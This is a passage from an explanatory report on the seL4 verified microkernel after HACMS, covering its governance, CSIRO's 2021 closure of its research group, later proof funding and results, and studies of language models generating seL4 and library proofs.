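*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that most of the software on the helicopter had no proof of correctness, and that engineers had to reason informally from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft. It argues that much of the code does not need a proof if the architecture already prevents it from doing serious harm.

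The article also says that this works less well when security depends on many components or very large ones, or when the architecture changes while the system is running. It says a theorem covering a whole system is feasible. Two years later, Heiser and colleagues still described proving the safety or security of a complete real-world system as their "ultimate goal".

Nearly all the published accounts come from people who built, funded or tested the vehicles. The Red Team was the closest to an outside judge, but DARPA paid it too. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team's members attended design meetings. They also reported flaws so that the builders could fix them. The attackers' close knowledge of the design made the tests harder to pass, but the tests were not an independent replication of the result. Draper's public report only summarises the findings, and the details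 are in separate assessments of each vehicle.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that developers can now build such systems "for a cost that is lower than traditional testing", but it gives no cost for the helicopter. seL4 itself took extra effort, which suggests a higher cost, so the claim is more plausible for a company that reuses the kernel without paying for its proof.

Some practical evidence supports this. The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned. In a later DARPA programme, the PROVERS INSPECTA team ran existing drone software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, and the software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. Fisher and colleagues are more cautious about savings. They note that certification already makes safety-critical software expensive, and suggest that moving some of that effort into proof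 might reduce the cost.

*The seL4 Microkernel* (2024), a paper on the company DornerWorks' work for Army ground vehicles, warns that proofs for the software above the kernel can be "prohibitively expensive". DornerWorks used virtual machines instead of writing native components for seL4. This saves work, but it doesn't make the software inside each virtual machine any more trustworthy.

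## Who has looked after seL4 and its proofs since HACMS?

NICTA released seL4's code and proofs as open source on 29 July 2014, during the second phase of HACMS and five years to the day after the group finished the functional correctness proof. Anyone could then run the kernel, change it, and recheck the proofs in Isabelle. iTnews' *NICTA open sources seL4 secure OS* reported that NICTA's partner in the release was General Dynamics, a US defence company that was considering seL4 for drones.

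NICTA released the kernel and its proofs under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to provide its source code. It released the libraries and tools under the BSD license, which has no such condition. A company could therefore build a proprietary product on seL4, but it had to share any kernel changes it shipped.

In 2020 seL4 still depended on one research group, though a company that designs a product around it commits itself for years. The kernel's open licence let other people continue the work but didn't ensure that anyone would. Heiser acknowledged the dependence in *the sel4 foundation what and why* (2020), on his blog microkerneldude. He named four technical leaders (himself, Elphinstone, Klein and Andronick) and argued that an independent organisation would make seL4 a safer choice for developers.

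### The seL4 Foundation

Data61 set up that organisation, the seL4 Foundation, in April 2020 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. CSIRO (2020) listed Data61, UNSW and four companies as founding members. HENSOLDT Cyber, in Munich, developed secure embedded systems, and Cog Systems and DornerWorks also worked on embedded systems. Ghost Locomotion, in California, was converting cars to drive themselves.

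Heiser chaired the first governing board. The other members were Andronick, Klein, Sascha Kegreiß of HENSOLDT Cyber, Daniel Potts of Ghost Locomotion, and John Launchbury, the former HACMS programme manager. Launchbury had since directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office and returned to Galois, the company that created Ivory. Half the board came from the group that had built the kernel, so the Foundation was not yet very independent of that group.

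The governing board looks after money, publicity and the seL4 brand. A separate technical steering committee oversees the kernel and its proofs. Its members contribute to the code and approve changes to it.

The seL4 Foundation also committed to publishing official releases with a clear statement of what the proofs cover, traceable to the code and the proofs. Without such statements, a supplier could switch on unverified options and still advertise a verified kernel. The launch announcement from the Linux Foundation (2020) quoted Launchbury as saying that seL4's code implements its specification "with ZERO functionality bugs", but did not mention that the proofs hold only for some configurations and under certain assumptions.

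### The break of 2021

On 14 April 2021, leaders of the verification work founded Proofcraft, which sells formal verification services. Andronick is its chief executive and Klein its chief scientist. A month later, CSIRO announced that it would close the Trustworthy Systems group. The group was already shrinking when Proofcraft was founded, and Heiser later said that it had lost more than half its members over the previous year.

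On 17 May, Data61's managers presented a new strategy to all staff. Three days later, the group's members received an email saying that their work did not fit the strategy, according to Heiser in microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021). By Heiser's count, about 14 full-time CSIRO staff and the equivalent of six at UNSW remained, compared with 31 researchers and engineers in 2010. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported that CSIRO would move people to AI projects or let them go, and that the wider restructure could affect up to 70 staff.

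Li Auto, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and A*STAR, Singapore's research agency, were reportedly interested in acquiring the team. But less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed the closure, UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering agreed to fund the group for six months, iTnews reported in *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. The group has been at UNSW since.

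Heiser writes that most of the group's projects for outside partners moved to UNSW too, but one partner cancelled a project worth millions of dollars. CSIRO also returned US Air Force money for research on timing channels.

### CSIRO's reasons and Heiser's replies

CSIRO told the press that formal methods were "a mature area of technology" with good support elsewhere. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, on the microkerneldude blog, Heiser replied that this was like calling combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. seL4 could keep programs out of each other's memory, but it could not yet guarantee processor time to urgent programs in every important case, or stop information from leaking through timing. The proofs also did not cover a kernel running on several processor cores, and nobody had proved the security of a complete system built on seL4.

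CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, made the commercial argument at a Senate hearing. He said that seL4 was mature and open source, which made it hard to build an industry on, and that a company based on it was "not really feasible in Australia". Sadler adds in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that Marshall regretted an earlier sale of microkernel technology to Qualcomm for a one-off fee. That technology had gone into two billion mobile devices without earning continuing royalties. Heiser answered that a growing number of Australian companies already based their business on the group's work. The Australian defence department was also funding a project, Laot, that used this work to protect critical infrastructure.

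Marshall's other reason was that Data61 would now concentrate on AI. Heiser objected that AI systems such as self-driving cars need protection from attackers, which HACMS had used seL4 to provide. He also pointed out that Data61 was keeping its blockchain research, which has less to do with AI than seL4 does.

Later events partly support both sides. The group's successors took until 2026 to finish one of the proofs that Heiser had described as under way, so plenty of work remained. But a private company, Proofcraft, finished it, which fits CSIRO's claim that others could carry on. Proofcraft is an Australian company built around seL4, but foreign governments support much of the seL4 work it announces, so it only partly satisfies Marshall's wish for an Australian industry.

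When the closure became public, iTnews quoted Heiser as saying that setting up the Foundation a year earlier had ensured that seL4 would survive without Data61.

### The Foundation becomes independent

In late 2025 the Foundation left the Linux Foundation and became a Swiss association with the legal name seL4 International. Its purpose and two governing bodies stayed the same.

The main reason was that organisations joining the seL4 Foundation also had to join the Linux Foundation, and few had any other reason to do so. According to Andronick's *seL4 Foundation Update*, a company with 100 to 499 employees paid US$10,000 a year to each body, and the Linux Foundation charged 9% for administration. The proposed new fee for such a company was 10,000 Swiss francs (about US$12,300), with nothing due to the Linux Foundation. There was also a new, cheaper tier for organisations with up to 20 people.

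UNSW and DornerWorks are still members, as is RTX, the parent company of Collins Aerospace, which succeeded the HACMS contractor Rockwell Collins. seL4's news pages also record these arrivals in 2025 and 2026:

| Member | Interest in seL4 |
|---|---|
| MEP | Sells a voice system for air traffic control that runs on seL4 |
| Neutrality | Is building a cloud-hosting platform that isolates customers from each other |
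| Gapfruit | Makes software for industrial controls and energy infrastructure |
| Riverside Research | Bought Cog Systems, a founding member, and continues its seL4 work |
| Trusted Computing Center of Excellence | Prepares supported software packages for US and allied defence users |
| Fraunhofer AISEC | Studies seL4 for embedded and networked devices |
| Australian National University | Develops programming languages for use with seL4; its researchers contributed to HACMS |
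| Cyberagentur | Funds cybersecurity research for the German government |

Andronick signed a November 2025 notice to the Linux Foundation as chief executive of the seL4 Foundation, while also heading Proofcraft. The same person therefore led both the organisation that vouches for the proofs and the company that writes many of them. This overlap is less worrying than it would be for an ordinary safety certificate, because the proofs are public and anyone can check them with Isabelle. But Isabelle can't check whether a summary written for customers leaves out an important assumption.

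### Who pays for proofs now

DARPA has continued to fund seL4 work through two later programmes, and Collins has led a team in both. HACMS had strengthened existing vehicles, while the next programme, CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering), was about designing systems from the start to withstand attacks. According to seL4's news pages, its results included a framework for verified initialisation and configuration. Initialisation had been a weak point in HACMS, where the proof covered only a model of the start-up program.

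The current programme, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), aims to make formal methods much easier to use. This is a sensible priority, given the tool misuse that Draper found in HACMS.

Two European agencies also support the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has backed proofs for 64-bit Arm processors and paid for seL4's new website and documentation. Germany's Cyberagentur, which the defence and interior ministries fund, launched five projects on formally verified computing, two of which include work on seL4. In one, Proofcraft and the company Kry10 are extending the proofs to multicore processors. Each core runs its own copy of the kernel, so the proof does not have to cover several cores changing the same kernel data at once.

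| Proof work | Supporter | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality on 64-bit Arm | NCSC | Finished in August 2026 |
| Mixed-criticality version on RISC-V | Not named by Proofcraft | Functional correctness finished in June 2026 |
| Mixed-criticality version on 64-bit Arm | DARPA, through PROVERS | Next step after RISC-V |
| A separate kernel on each core | Cyberagentur | In progress |

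### What the new proofs allow

In a mixed-criticality system, software that must not fail shares a processor with less critical software. For example, a car might run its brake control alongside a network driver. The standard version of seL4 runs the ready thread with the highest priority. The network driver may need a high priority because it has to respond quickly, but if it then gets stuck in a loop, the brake control never runs. Memory protection doesn't prevent this because it doesn't limit how much processor time the driver uses.

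The mixed-criticality version of seL4 gives threads time budgets. A driver might get 2 milliseconds in every 10, and once it has used them, the kernel runs something else until the next period. Developers could already use this version, but it had no proof of functional correctness until June 2026, when Proofcraft finished one for RISC-V, an open processor design. Developers using RISC-V can now have time budgets in a verified kernel.

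The proof does not show that a particular car meets its deadlines. To show that, engineers would need a formal way to reason about the timing of everything running on the kernel. Heiser wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet developed one or was funding the work.

Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm in 2024 and the integrity proof in 2025. The confidentiality proof of August 2026 was the first for 64-bit Arm to rule out leaks through the kernel, though it does not cover leaks through timing. A designer who moves a drone's mission computer from 32-bit to 64-bit Arm can now have a proof that the camera software cannot learn the encryption keys through the kernel, if the configuration meets the proof's assumptions.

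A third change made the confidentiality proof easier to use. The proof had required a fixed timetable for switching between isolated groups of programs, which developers had to compile into the kernel. Since version 15.0.0, released in 2026, a system can load a different timetable while running. It can use long time slices while its virtual machines start, then shorter ones so that every group responds quickly. Proofcraft wrote and verified the new code.

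### Can AI make proof cheaper?

The original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on general proof tools, and people have had to repair and extend it as the kernel has changed. Because the proofs are open source, researchers can use them to test whether language models could do some of this work.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs. Each step came with an explanation of why it worked, which the same model had written before this training. They then tested the model on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. It had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and Isabelle checked the results.

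The model proved 341 of the theorems, or 52%. With only five attempts it proved 37%. The earlier best result on seL4 was 27%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. Success varied with the kind of proof:

| Kind of proof | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Handling of capDL descriptions | 89 of 123 (72%) |
| Access control | 47 of 84 (56%) |
| Confidentiality | 101 of 233 (43%) |
| Refinement to the C code | 13 of 46 (28%) |

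The researchers gave the model the definitions and earlier lemmas that the human proofs had used. On one set of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. An engineer writing a new proof must work out which facts are needed, and sometimes prove them first. The 341 successful proofs were also short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. People had already written every theorem, whereas deciding what to prove is a large part of verifying a new kernel.

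So the 52% suggests that models could help with routine repairs after a change to the kernel, where the theorems and most of the lemmas already exist. It does not mean that a model could have done half of the original work. The model tested was small, and the best models at the end of 2026 would probably do better, but general ability may not be enough. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models failed on a seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. The models misused one of the project's own proof methods and cited lemmas that do not exist.

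A much larger effort followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 places where a test program calls into a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

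These properties are much narrower than seL4's. They mostly do not specify what the output should be, so an image library that turned every photograph into a plain grey square could satisfy them. seL4's proofs also cover what the kernel's operations do and whether they keep programs isolated from each other. Those proofs required someone to write a full specification and decide what isolation should mean, and that work would still be needed even if the proofs took less effort.

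They also make claims of verification harder to judge. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people could once assume a "formally verified" system had meaningful proofs, because the work was so hard and other experts examined it closely. AI now produces far more proofs than those experts can review. Keles therefore wants anyone making such a claim to state which properties have been proved and what the proofs assume.
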